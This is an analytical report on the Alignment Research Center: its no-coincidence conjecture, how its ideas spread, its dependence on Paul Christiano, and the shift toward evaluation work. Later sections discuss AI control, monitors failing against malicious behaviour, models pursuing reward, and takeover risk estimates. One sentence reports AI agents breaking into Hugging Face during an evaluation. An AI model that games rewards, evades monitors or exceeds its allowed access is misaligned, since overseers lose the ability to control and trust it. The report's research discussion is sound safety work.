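For example, when *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit acted like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we'd expect about a thousand matches. The chance of no matches would be about e^(−1,024), which has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. Yet a circuit that flips every bit never produces a match, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

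ARC conjectured that every circuit without a match has some such reason, and that a fairly short piece of advice can point it out. More exactly, there should be an efficient checking algorithm for which:

- Some short piece of advice makes the checker accept, whenever the circuit really has no matches.
- No advice makes it accept for 99 percent of random circuits.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman explains why the conjecture should interest complexity theorists, who study how much work different problems require. If the checker had to reject every circuit that has a match, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that true claims of the form "no input does this" always have short proofs. Whether NP = coNP is an open question, but most experts think it is false. Allowing the checker to make mistakes makes the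 conjecture much weaker, and so more likely to be true. Neyman also wrote that if the conjecture is false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks can be explained in the way it hopes and change direction.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin took up the conjecture in October of the same year. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) credited it to ARC and looked for a version that applies to neural networks. Scott Aaronson is a well-known complexity theorist, the kind of reader Neyman hoped to interest.

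They replaced the circuit with a random network. The coincidence they consider is that no input in a chosen set makes all the network's outputs negative. Suppose a network has ten outputs, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Any one input then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making them all negative. Among 10,240 inputs, we'd expect ten to do so, and if the inputs behaved independently, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. But if every input gave nearly the same outputs, usually none would make them all negative, and there would be nothing to explain. The conjecture therefore makes sense only for networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent.

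Dunbar and Aaronson showed that whether a network does this depends on its activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. As a suitably scaled network becomes deeper and wider, its outputs for different inputs approach independence exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed values.

ReLU, a common activation function, fails this test because its average output is positive. Every input therefore gives the neurons the same positive average, which the next layer's weights turn into a shared contribution to the outputs. By their formula, two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two, and it continues to rise towards 1. If about 0.4 is subtracted from ReLU to make its average zero, a starting correlation of 0.5 instead falls to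 about 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually approaches zero.

ARC first stated the conjecture for ordinary circuits instead of reversible ones, but ran into a problem. Many deep random circuits give the same output for every input, so a constant output was no coincidence. Dunbar and Aaronson found the corresponding problem in ReLU networks and a simple way to avoid it.

Their result is only a first step because it relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width may have to grow exponentially with depth. They proposed a new setting for the conjecture but did not show whether the short explanations exist there. The paper is a clear case of adoption, since they extended ARC's question without claiming a separate agenda.

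The conjecture also attracted a follow-up on the Alignment Forum. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that a slightly weakened version of ARC's statement implies an arbitrarily stronger one, given an assumption the author considers plausible. If the assumption holds, refuting the stronger version would also refute the weaker one.

### Other responses to ARC's work

Two people who are not among ARC's known researchers wrote about heuristic arguments more generally. In November 2024, three weeks after Hilton's overview, Oliver Daniels published a long LessWrong post on concrete methods for heuristic estimation in neural networks. In April 2025, Dmitry Vaintrob published a post making the best case for heuristic arguments. These posts show that the ideas reached people outside ARC, but one post from each writer is far less than a research programme.

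In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave interpretability researchers a more practical way to take part by publishing *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC more or less fully understood one with 32 parameters but, despite a lot of work, failed to fully understand one with 432. Anyone can try to explain these networks without first accepting ARC's account of alignment, and at least one reader began interpreting one. The collection is also a good test of other people's methods, because a method that can't explain a 432-parameter network has little chance of fully explaining a language model.

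ARC's work has attracted complexity theorists, interpretability researchers and forum writers, but their responses are recent and mostly small. Citations and forum posts don't include people who used ARC's ideas without crediting them, so actual adoption is probably larger.

### Amplification and debate

The proposals Christiano published before founding ARC are a useful comparison. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Wiblin calls it a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. Christiano also proposed amplification. In 2018 he, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges between them.

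Other researchers could work on these ideas without joining Christiano. For instance, Evan Hubinger built his research plan on amplification while working at MIRI, which had a very different approach to alignment.

Irving has had the more independent career. He went on to DeepMind, then joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as a research director and later became its chief scientist. In May 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would leave to start a nonprofit alignment research organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area.

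It is too early to call this organisation a descendant of debate. Irving expects it to pursue a portfolio of approaches to alignment, none of which he thinks is very likely to work, and he hasn't said how much of the portfolio will involve debate. He also helped invent debate, so he doesn't fit the pattern of a student who leaves to develop a teacher's ideas. He still follows ARC's work, and ARC thanked him for comments on its post about random networks.

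Amplification and debate seem to have spread further than anything from ARC's early years, and publication could be part of the reason. But there are at least two other large differences, one of which is that amplification and debate were easier to test. Researchers can ask people to judge a debate between existing models, then check whether the judges reach the right answer. In ELK's central case, people can't check the answer, so it is hard even to tell whether an experiment has succeeded.

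The other difference is support from large organisations. Christiano and Irving developed debate at OpenAI, where they had models, engineers and colleagues who could take over the work. Irving writes that when he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI developer because of its models and scale. He now considers this a mistake and sees much more room for independent research. He also argues that safety work inside AI companies tends to explore a fairly narrow set of strategies. If so, an ARC researcher with a new theoretical problem would have had far fewer places to pursue it than a researcher whose idea suited the companies.

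The comparison can't separate these causes. Even if Christiano had published a detailed account of heuristic arguments in 2023, the approach would still have been harder to test than debate and less useful to an AI company.

### Does late publication explain the missing agendas?

Comparing ARC's ideas with one another removes some of these differences, since the ideas all came from the same small group. The no-coincidence conjecture fits the publication explanation best. It had no known outside users while it was private, and two academics built on it within months of its release. However, Aaronson was unusually receptive because he already had a grant for work on complexity theory and AI alignment. The same post might have had no effect on most of his colleagues.

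ELK fits poorly with the explanation that a lack of publication was the main obstacle. ARC published it in detail in its first year, ran a prize contest and wrote up the results at length. On LessWrong, the report has 90 comments and the prize results have 50. If the explanation were right, ELK should have been the most likely of ARC's early ideas to give a former researcher an agenda, but it isn't known to have done so.

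Publication doesn't guarantee attention either. The November 2025 LessWrong post about the MSP has 11 comments, and the October 2024 post about ARC's first empirical paper has none. Comments are a poor measure of influence, especially among academics, but these counts suggest people found ARC's formal work harder to discuss than the story of the stolen diamond.

ARC's problems also became more precise as it published more. The physicist in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* had struggled to turn ELK into experiments, but by late 2025 could read a clear post on the MSP and found ARC's problems "astonishingly concrete". The additional publications and the more precise problems could each have made it easier for outsiders to contribute, and we can't tell from one visitor's experience which mattered more.

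The explanation is weakest for the founders of descendant agendas, who by definition have worked inside the parent group. Xu didn't need a blog post to learn the no-coincidence conjecture, and Neyman wrote that post. ARC also supported Matolcsi in publishing posts largely critical of its plans, so it doesn't seem to have prevented people from taking its ideas elsewhere.

Late publication could still have made it harder for former researchers to start something new, because funders and future colleagues need a written explanation of the idea they are being asked to support or work on. If ARC hadn't published the background, a former researcher would have had to write it before they could explain what was new about their own proposal. Matolcsi's three posts take about half an hour to read, and much of that explains ARC's plan so that readers can follow his objections.

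## What researchers say about dependence on Paul Christiano

People who work at ARC can learn unpublished ideas from their colleagues, but only if the colleagues can explain them. Two people who spent months there have written that they left without properly understanding its plan or one of its central ideas. Others picked up large parts of the research quickly, and one staff member said ARC had its fastest year while Christiano was working for the government. This testimony fits a limited dependence on Christiano. Until about 2025, the full plan existed mainly in his and Mark Xu's heads, partly because nobody had finished working it out.

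All of the witnesses have a stake in the subject, and some saw only a little of ARC.

| Witness | Time at ARC | When they wrote | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Matolcsi | Fifteen months on staff | 2025, after leaving | Left because he had stopped believing in the agenda |
| Dmitry Vaintrob | Work trial of about three months | April 2025, and earlier in comments on Hilton's overview | Long-standing critic who promotes a research agenda of his own |
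| The 2025 visitor | Two weeks | December 2025 | Came as Mike Winer's guest and encourages readers to apply |
| Mark Xu | At least three years and five months | August 2022 | Describes a method he learned largely from Christiano |
| Jacob Hilton | June 2023 or earlier to the present | October 2024 and soon after | Ran ARC for much of Christiano's absence |
| Eric Neyman | Intern in 2022, later on staff | November 2025 | Reports on his own team's progress in a post that advertises jobs |
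| Mike Winer | Affiliated by late 2025 | 2026 | Describes his employer's plan |

### Matolcsi's fifteen months

Matolcsi's account is the best evidence for dependence. Before publishing his delayed write-ups, he wanted to present the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who had the fullest vision of it. He never managed to, despite long conversations with his colleagues. When he published, he warned readers that where he said ARC had no solution to a problem, someone there might have one he hadn't understood.

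ARC seems to have rated his understanding more highly than he did. It announced his posts on its blog as an exploration of its big-picture vision, and the ARC researcher who replied to him in 2025 thought he had described the plan, the common objections and ARC's usual answers well. The test he set himself may have been too hard, since a researcher can know a plan well enough to work on it, or to depart from it, without being able to satisfy the two people who devised it.

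Some of what Matolcsi couldn't learn may not have been worked out yet. For example, he had never understood how ARC would decide which facts about a model needed explaining. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025" on this, and that it now had much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions. Christiano has an interest in presenting the old confusion as solved, but his remark makes it less likely that he had a complete answer that his colleagues couldn't get from him.

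Disagreement is also easy to mistake for a failure to understand. One commenter under Matolcsi's post explained the intuition behind the plan: ordinary training already determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from others, without anyone specifying this, so a search for explanations might learn to make the same choices. Matolcsi, who apparently wrote the reply, understood the argument and accepted this picture of training, but objected that the search would also have to expose scheming reliably, even when doing so didn't help explain the model's performance.

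Matolcsi's account contains one sign that colleagues relied on Christiano's confidence. Matolcsi gave the ambitious plan roughly no chance, while he understood that others at ARC usually gave it 10 to 20 percent. The researcher who replied to him took several of his objections seriously, but added that Christiano, who had by then been in government for a year, still seemed to think ARC could resolve all of them. Deferring to an experienced colleague is normal in research, but it is hard to start a new programme from a belief you hold mainly because someone else holds it.

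### What changed Vaintrob's mind

Dmitry Vaintrob, who wrote the April 2025 post making the best case for heuristic arguments, had spent about three months at ARC on a work trial the previous spring. He liked his colleagues and much of their research, but left unconvinced by the basic idea. ARC wanted a single formal language for both proofs and statistical estimates. He thought this was like concluding that, because DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, one theory must cover both subjects.

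He changed his mind after talking with Scott Aaronson and thinking further. He had been missing the no-coincidence principle, which holds that every surprising property of a circuit has a reason. In one of his examples, a large circuit takes many bits as input and never outputs five zeros. There might be a logical reason, such as a final step that always writes a 1. Or the last output bit might depend on only three of the input bits. Three bits have eight possible settings, so a rule chosen at random would give 1 for all eight with probability 1/256, which is not very surprising. If the last bit depended on twenty input bits, there would be about a million settings, and the same result would be practically impossible by chance. The dependence on only three bits therefore explains most of the coincidence, though it doesn't prove that the circuit never outputs five zeros. If the principle is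 true, a theory of these reasons has to cover both logical reasons and probabilistic explanations like this one.

While Vaintrob was at ARC, several people told him about the principle, and he thinks Christiano himself laid out the formal version for him. He tried for some time to understand it but failed. He later skimmed Neyman's write-up, which he thought was good, but he still didn't grasp the key intuition. He then learned it from someone who didn't work at ARC.

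This suggests that the explanation was a bigger obstacle than Vaintrob's ability. He had the same mathematical training before and after the conversation, and Aaronson didn't have to share Christiano's intuitions about alignment to help him. Vaintrob suspects that sharing an academic language with Aaronson helped, and admits that his respect for Aaronson, whom he didn't expect to hold silly views, probably did too. If respect mattered, Aaronson may have persuaded him to reconsider an idea he had already dismissed. Vaintrob spent less than three months working on the agenda, because understanding it wasn't the main task of his trial.

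Vaintrob blames some of the confusion on ARC's choice of examples. ARC often introduced heuristic arguments with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians have a convincing informal argument that there are infinitely many such pairs, but no proof. He considers the example largely misleading, especially for mathematicians, because number theory doesn't combine logic and statistics the way ARC hopes to for circuits. He still thinks ARC lacks results exciting enough to show the field is productive.

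Vaintrob is also a reason to be less sure that ARC has produced zero descendant agendas. He ends his 2025 post by promoting a research agenda that he and others had begun in the previous few weeks with PIBBSS, a research organisation. The agenda applies renormalisation to neural networks. Renormalisation is a set of methods from physics for finding simple large-scale behaviour in systems with many interacting parts. His three months at ARC could count as training, and he calls this work a cousin of heuristic arguments. But the methods come from physics, and the work began before the conversation that convinced him ARC's idea made sense. That is good evidence that the problem came from somewhere else, so the agenda probably doesn't count. If later work on it drew heavily on ARC's ideas, he would be a stronger candidate than anyone who left the permanent staff.

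### A method built on intuition

Xu's 2022 essay *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* is useful because he had learned ARC's method and was trying to teach it. He wrote that most of the content came from extensive conversations with Christiano. He described a theorist as working much like an experimenter, but testing ideas against thought experiments and small worked cases instead of measurements. Before starting ARC's usual cycle of proposals and counterexamples, the theorist decides what should happen in a realistic case, then in cases simple enough to solve by hand. Xu switched between these activities constantly, and would have worried if he had spent more than about three days on only one.

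One of Xu's examples has two cameras pointed at a diamond. Each camera shows the diamond if it is there or if someone has hacked that camera. An AI asked about the diamond should report whether it is really there, not whether both cameras show it, because someone might have hacked both. If any hack affects both cameras at once, each camera shows a diamond whenever "diamond or hack" is true. Swapping "diamond" and "hack" wouldn't change what either camera shows, so no algorithm could use this description to tell them apart. Xu then asks what the real situation contains that the simplified one leaves out.

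A reader can learn that much from the page, but the later steps are harder to teach. Xu thinks that if researchers can solve every case intuitively, their intuition must already be following some algorithm, and their job is to sharpen the intuition until they can write the algorithm down. He wrote that examples of this from ARC's own work would need too much context, and he said the same about detailed examples of finding cases where an algorithm fails. Of the four activities in his account, these are the two that turn a collection of cases into a method and then test it.

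The essay partly supports the view that ARC produced few independent research agendas because it depended on Christiano. People learned important parts of the method by talking to him, and his closest colleague found those parts hard to put in writing. The essay also shows that at least one other person could learn them. Matolcsi named Xu alongside Christiano as someone who held the whole vision, so ARC depended on two people by the time Christiano left for government.

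The essay also suggests a reason for the lack of founders that has little to do with Christiano. Xu's process starts with a task that somebody has already chosen. He advises theorists to ask before each calculation what they hope to learn, to produce concrete signs of progress within days or weeks, and to be wary of unguided exploration. One reader objected that this advice would have kept Charles Darwin off the *Beagle*, where he spent five years as a naturalist without a theory of evolution. After Darwin later realised how breeders change animals, he took about a year, with little visible progress, to realise that nature could do the same. Xu presented his advice as one approach to one kind of research. But someone who learned to work only this way would get better at solving a given problem while getting less practice at finding a new one.

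### People who learned parts of it quickly

The visitor in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* had a very different experience from Matolcsi. After two weeks, the visitor could explain in plain terms that ARC wanted to do better than sampling because a model with billions of users may need a failure rate closer to one in 10^30, and nobody could run enough tests to confirm that.

The visitor compared ARC to a university computer science laboratory. Researchers had their own projects, met regularly to deal with bottlenecks, published papers and gave talks. Much of the day went to arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. The visitor mentions Christiano only as ARC's founder and credits one of Neyman's blog posts with explaining the agenda well. This is good evidence that by late 2025 a newcomer could start useful work without Christiano. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer could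 understand the whole plan without him, because the visitor had to learn only one principle and a few problems that suited a physicist, while Matolcsi was trying to reconstruct every step from a mathematical estimate to a safe AI.

None of ARC's researchers can fully define which methods count as "mechanistic", but ARC says its opinions about this are strong enough to guide the research. We can also check whether the researchers share this judgement by comparing their examples, which would probably conflict if only Christiano could apply the term reliably.

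They don't seem to. In Neyman's example, described earlier, the estimator keeps its original guess for every input it hasn't checked. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, uses a problem from number theory. Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 200 (an invented result). Sampling would put the average at 0.2. Winer's mechanistic estimator starts from the guess that the scores cancel out and that knowing one score doesn't help predict another, so it divides 200 by all 1.07 billion numbers and gets about 0.0000002.

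Neyman and Winer treat unchecked cases the same way, although they word their informal tests differently. Neyman offers the absence of random sampling as a rough guide, which he says isn't entirely correct, while Winer explains that a mechanistic method can choose at random which cases to examine. These are only two examples, and the men had discussed the concept with each other and probably with Christiano, but the concept appears to be tacit knowledge that the group shares.

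Winer doubts, however, that anyone at ARC can explain mechanistic anomaly detection precisely, so a researcher who failed to learn that part of the plan from Christiano may have had nothing precise to learn.

### ARC while Christiano was in government

Christiano's time in government, from April 2024 to the summer of 2026, is the closest thing to a test of whether ARC depended on him. If ARC had relied on his intuitions, it should have slowed down or kept following his last instructions. Neyman writes in *ARC progress update* that progress in 2025 was the fastest since his own internship, which suggests ARC was less dependent than that. His comparison has a gap, though, because he spent part of the time since then finishing his PhD. He credits most of the progress to the new goal of outperforming sampling, a reason unrelated to who was in charge.

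ARC's progress toward that goal began with a problem in which several flat boundaries pass in random directions through the centre of a high-dimensional space. The task is to estimate how likely a random point is to lie on the chosen side of all of them. ARC's method adds one boundary at a time. After each addition, it replaces the exact answer, which quickly becomes unmanageable, with the closest simple polynomial. A larger computing budget allows a more complicated polynomial. In 100 dimensions, with enough computation for a million samples, the polynomial can have degree three, because 100³ is a million. The researchers also made progress on a network in which one layer is trained, but they hadn't solved that case by the end of 2025.

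Hilton's statements suggest that people other than Christiano helped to choose the new direction. After he published ARC's overview in October 2024, Vaintrob criticised it at length in the comments. He thought ARC was building too much on one unproven idea, and compared it to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from simple computer programs. Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations. He replied by separating four claims and saying how firmly he held each:

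- Explanations of neural networks should be mathematical, rather than stories that people find convincing. He was comfortable defending this.
- A good explanation should account for how surprising a behaviour is, in a sense that one can measure. He found this quite promising.
- The mathematics should be based loosely on assumptions of independence. This was a reasonable best guess, and ARC shouldn't be too attached to it.
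- Explanations should satisfy a list of more specific formal properties. He thought this was probably too specific, and that ARC had focused on it too much in the past.

Hilton prefaced the list by saying that opinions at ARC would differ. ARC's newly released paper on formal properties covered work done mostly in 2023, when Christiano was still there, so Hilton was criticising a focus from Christiano's time. He also wanted ARC to look for concrete cases that would quickly either convince others of its intuitions or show ARC that they were wrong. ARC adopted a test of that kind, competing with sampling, the following year. Hilton thanked Xu, Neyman, Victor Lecomte and two others for comments on the overview, but not Christiano. This is only slight evidence that Hilton worked without Christiano, because people don't always list everyone they consult.

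Christiano still took part in the research, however. On its blog, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the result on wide random networks, published in May 2026, as joint work with Wilson Wu, George Robinson, Winer, Lecomte and Christiano, without specifying what each of them did. The method came from Christiano's 2022 paper with Neyman and Xu. ARC's best-known achievement of the period therefore used both his earlier ideas and some of his time.

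How much time Christiano spent on this is unclear, and even a small amount could have mattered a great deal. In 2023, a typical researcher at ARC saw an adviser about twice a week. If each meeting lasted an hour, advising four researchers would have taken eight hours a week. Christiano could therefore have had a full-time government job and still advised everyone almost as much as before by working one day each weekend. The credit is consistent with that, but also with his having contributed a few suggestions to a single paper.

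The team had also grown since 2023, so it could have progressed faster even if each person was less productive without Christiano. We don't know how fast it would have progressed if he had stayed. The period is good evidence that ARC could function without his daily direction, but weak evidence about whether the group needed his ideas.

It also tests the whole group, while new agendas usually come from one or two people. A team can combine Winer's physics and Robinson's number theory with Xu's knowledge of the overall plan, but anyone who leaves takes only their own expertise. ARC could have become fairly independent of Christiano while its researchers still depended on each other.

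### What studies of mentorship predict

Researchers have studied the same problem in fields with many more people. In the early 1970s, Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, interviewed scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of the laboratories he studied got a laser working from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, though contact didn't guarantee success.

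If theory works the same way, people who trained beside Christiano should be able to do things that readers of ARC's papers can't. Vaintrob's experience doesn't fit this well, because contact with Christiano failed and a conversation with an outsider worked. The comparison may not hold anyway, because a laboratory can soon tell whether it has learned the skill by checking whether its laser works. ARC's researchers had no such check until they began comparing their methods with sampling.

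Malmgren and colleagues (2010) used a family tree of mathematicians, which records who supervised whom, to count how many students each person went on to train. Students of prolific mentors trained more students than expected if they studied early in the mentor's career, and fewer if they studied late. On a simple reading, Christiano's first trainees would do well, because he founded ARC fairly early in his career. The comparison is limited because mathematicians usually supervise students who will have to find their own problems, while ARC employed people to work on ARC's problems. A count of students is also a poor substitute for a count of new agendas.

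The most relevant study is by Liénard and colleagues (2018), who looked at biomedical researchers, many of them neuroscientists, who had one mentor as graduate students and another as postdocs. The researchers were more likely to succeed in academia if their mentors had different expertise and they combined the two in their own work. If the same holds at ARC, founders will come from those who arrived with a second body of ideas, such as Wu, Winer and Robinson. Most of them joined recently or have only just left. Vaintrob fits the pattern, since he brought ideas from physics to questions close to ARC's, but he is a single case.

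These studies describe averages over many people in established fields, where a trainee can apply for jobs at hundreds of universities. ARC has few permanent theorists, and few places would pay them to start a theoretical alignment programme. Good mentors may also attract people who would have succeeded anyway. We can use the studies to decide which patterns to look for at ARC, but not to estimate how many founders it should have produced.

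### Three explanations for the same testimony

The researchers describe at least three different problems, but no one describes an idea that only Christiano could use. Vaintrob's problem was mostly with how ideas were explained, since a better account of an existing idea changed his mind. Matolcsi's looks more like the ordinary difficulty of unfinished research, since Christiano has said that ARC had no clear view on one of the questions that troubled Matolcsi most. Xu's essay is the best evidence that ARC relied on intuitions that were hard to write down, but Xu had acquired those intuitions himself.

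Dependence on Christiano probably made it harder to leave with a complete agenda before 2025, because someone who didn't feel able to restate the plan would have struggled to say which parts were worth keeping. But so few people left in those years that this can explain only a small part of the shortage of independent agendas. It also can't explain why Xu, who understood the plan more fully than anyone except Christiano, isn't known to have started an agenda.

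ARC could distinguish the three explanations with fairly little effort by repeating Matolcsi's test with more people. Several ARC researchers and a few outsiders who had read only the published posts would each write a short account of the plan. Christiano and Xu would then grade the accounts without knowing who wrote them. If the outsiders did as well as the staff, documentation would no longer be the problem. If the staff did well and the outsiders badly, the knowledge would be tacit but shared. If Christiano and Xu disagreed about which accounts were right, the plan would still be unsettled.

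In a second test, ARC could write ten estimation methods that its researchers hadn't seen and ask each of them to judge alone whether each method was mechanistic. Two people guessing would agree on all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. Close agreement among people who had never worked with Christiano would be strong evidence that the group could pass on its judgement without him. If they agreed only after hearing his answers, that would support the dependence explanation better than anything his colleagues have written so far.

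## The pull of empirical and evaluation work

A researcher can understand ARC's methods and still decide that other work is more useful. By 2025, organisations that evaluate AI models employed about eight times as many people as ARC and the agent foundations groups combined, so evaluation work could plausibly have drawn away people who would have founded theoretical programmes. Direct evidence for this is thinner, since the only former ARC theorist known to have explained his departure left because he had stopped believing in the plan.

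### Reasons for moving

Beth Barnes, the best-known person to leave for evaluation work, had joined ARC to start the project that became METR, so she wasn't giving up theory.

Christiano left theory for a time, though as ARC's founder he was never a candidate to start an independent agenda from its work. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment to its board describes his government work as evaluating frontier models and finding ways to reduce their risks. That would fit a pull towards urgent work, but a job description is weak evidence of motive. His return to ARC is better evidence because he explained it. In *Returning to ARC* he acknowledged that there were many urgent things to do in alignment and explained why he was passing up so many of them. He also left open doing more advising later. He can now do little evaluation work, because the board appointment requires him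 to recuse himself from all model evaluations in his government role.

David Matolcsi gave a different reason. He had become very sceptical of ARC's agenda, and he thought his colleagues would also do other things with their careers if they were as pessimistic as he was. That could have made him leave even if nobody had been hiring, but the jobs available may have affected what he did next. He joined the European AI Office in 2025, a year after it opened. If he had lost confidence two years earlier, he would have had fewer alternatives to starting a theoretical project of his own.

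To separate the two motives, we would need to ask people who left whether they would have stayed if they had still believed in the theory, and whether they would have tried a different theoretical problem if the other job hadn't existed. Matolcsi's posts mostly answer the first question.

In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, written in late 2024, Mark Xu guessed that an alignment researcher reading it had about a 45 percent chance of doing more good in AI control (getting useful work safely out of AIs that may be working against their overseers). He still spent most of his own time on ARC's agenda. If he has since left ARC for control research, he would be the clearest example of an ARC theorist drawn to empirical work.

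*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, illustrates how the motives can combine through two imaginary new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly concludes that she has no traction on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets some small but tangible results, and continues. Matolcsi's path closely resembles Alice's, since he left ARC for a policy body in January 2025, although he had worked on the theory for more than a year. Both Alice and Matolcsi had failed to make progress before they took up the other work available to them.

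### How the field grew

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the most detailed recent headcount, listing 67 active technical organisations with 604 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one). The table totals these entries by type of work.

| Type of work | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
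| ARC and agent foundations | 12 | 2% |
| Everything else | 288 | 48% |

Most of the last row is empirical too, since 190 of the 288 are in a miscellaneous category that consists mainly of experimental research.

Of the 604 people, 243 (about 40 percent) worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later. This group included everyone in the evaluations row and only one person who worked on agent foundations.

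The figures are rough guesses that the author made after looking at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed. Another noticed that the author kept revising past figures upwards, and suggested that the count might be missing a third to a half of the field. The count also puts each organisation in a single category, so all 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute are counted as evaluators even though the institute had an alignment team.

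The list probably undercounts theory more than most areas, because it includes very few people who work alone. Abram Demski, for instance, isn't on it. Other rows also include some theorists. Adding Timaeus (which applies singular learning theory to neural networks), the interdisciplinary group PIBBSS and Vincent Conitzer's group on multi-agent alignment would bring theory to 33 people, still only about 5 percent.

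Conference papers show a similar imbalance. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model sorted them by title and abstract, putting 657 under interpretability and 27 under agent foundations. It put only 55 under evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so the count clearly leaves out a lot of work released in other forms. It can easily leave out theory published on forums too. Neither the headcount nor the paper count covers grants or vacancies, which would show more directly what someone leaving ARC could choose from.

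Theory may once have been a much larger part of the field. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, put the number of alignment researchers at about 300 and complained that many of them were doing "blue-sky theory". The essay was arguing for more work on real models, and it probably used "theory" in a broader sense than this report does. Even so, it is hard to imagine the same complaint about the field in 2025.

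Researchers disagree about how much alignment work has been lost in the process. In June 2026, the post *PSA* argued that very few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and listed only ARC, a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. One reply put the number at a few hundred, because it also counted people who study how models generalise, examine their internal workings or develop better ways to supervise them. The reply agreed that methods meant to work at any level of capability had received much less investment, and explained that many researchers now hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and improve their methods as they go.

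Another reply to *PSA* probably explains the pull best. Incremental work looks more exciting as AI improves, because the problems in existing systems get closer to the long-run problems that worried researchers. In 2021 someone who wanted to understand how an AI might deceive its overseers had to imagine most of the details. By 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A theorist could therefore turn to experiments and still work on the question that had brought them to ARC.

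Some people have moved in the other direction. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had joined with Timaeus to found Sequent, a nonprofit that will pursue a portfolio of neglected approaches. Its founders doubt that the AI companies' empirical programmes will give us confidence in a superintelligent system before anyone trains it. Sequent is probably the organisation Geoffrey Irving had announced a month earlier. A job at an institute known for evaluations can evidently lead to founding an agenda, although it is too early to know how much theory Sequent will do.

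### Christiano's case for and against ARC

Christiano's argument for returning to ARC includes a good reason for other people to work elsewhere. He sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down, meaning that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. That leaves a 70 to 80 percent chance that the methods hold up in principle, though developers could still implement them badly and lose control. In a reply below *Returning to ARC*, he calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He also thinks developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now, which leaves plenty of useful work for people who aren't theorists.

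Christiano argues for ARC's work on the grounds that existing methods are likely to fail together. Many researchers try to adjust training so that models generalise well, but sufficiently capable models may learn to pursue whatever gets rewarded in training, regardless of the details of the setup. Monitoring stops working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Better detection would show developers they had a problem but wouldn't necessarily give them a solution. If all this happened, more work of the same kind would mainly give people more time, probably months or years, to find another approach. Christiano expects that period to be chaotic and would rather do some of the thinking in advance.

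He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. The reduction is small because several conditions have to hold. At the middle of his range, existing methods have a 25 percent chance of breaking down, and ARC has about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. If these are independent, the chance of both is 2.5 percent, and in some of those cases people would have avoided a takeover without ARC's help.

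For comparison, suppose that poor implementation has a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of causing a takeover. An implementation project that removed one twenty-fifth of that risk would also reduce the total by 0.4 percentage points. It is hard to say whether a group of ARC's size could do that, and two well-informed researchers could easily disagree and choose different careers.

Christiano thinks that building scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, with a bit of effort left for fundamentally new methods like ARC's. He can believe this and still think the safety community undervalues ARC's kind of research. When theory has only a few dozen people, one more makes a bigger difference to it than to a field of several hundred.

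One commenter on *Returning to ARC* denied that there are existing alignment methods worth scaling up. The commenter argued that, in practice, most of what people call alignment consists of adding training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, which has little chance of working on superintelligent AI. Christiano replied that he does count such adjustments as methods and thinks they are more likely to help than the commenter does. If the commenter is right, researchers have less to gain from implementing existing methods well and more reason to look for new ones.

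### Short timelines and new programmes

Christiano argues for working at ARC, and much of his argument doesn't apply to founding something new. ARC already has a research team, a defined problem and some early results. A founder would first have to find a problem, raise money and recruit people, which could take years.

Suppose a theoretical programme needs six years to produce something useful, an experimental project needs one, and each matters only if it finishes before AI makes human researchers obsolete. If the chance of AI doing so is the same every year and the median date is *m* years away, a project that takes *t* years has a 2^(−*t*/*m*) chance of finishing in time.

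| Median arrival | One-year project finishes in time | Six-year programme finishes in time | How much more valuable the longer programme must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 97% | 81% | 1.2 times |
| 3 years | 79% | 25% | 3.2 times |

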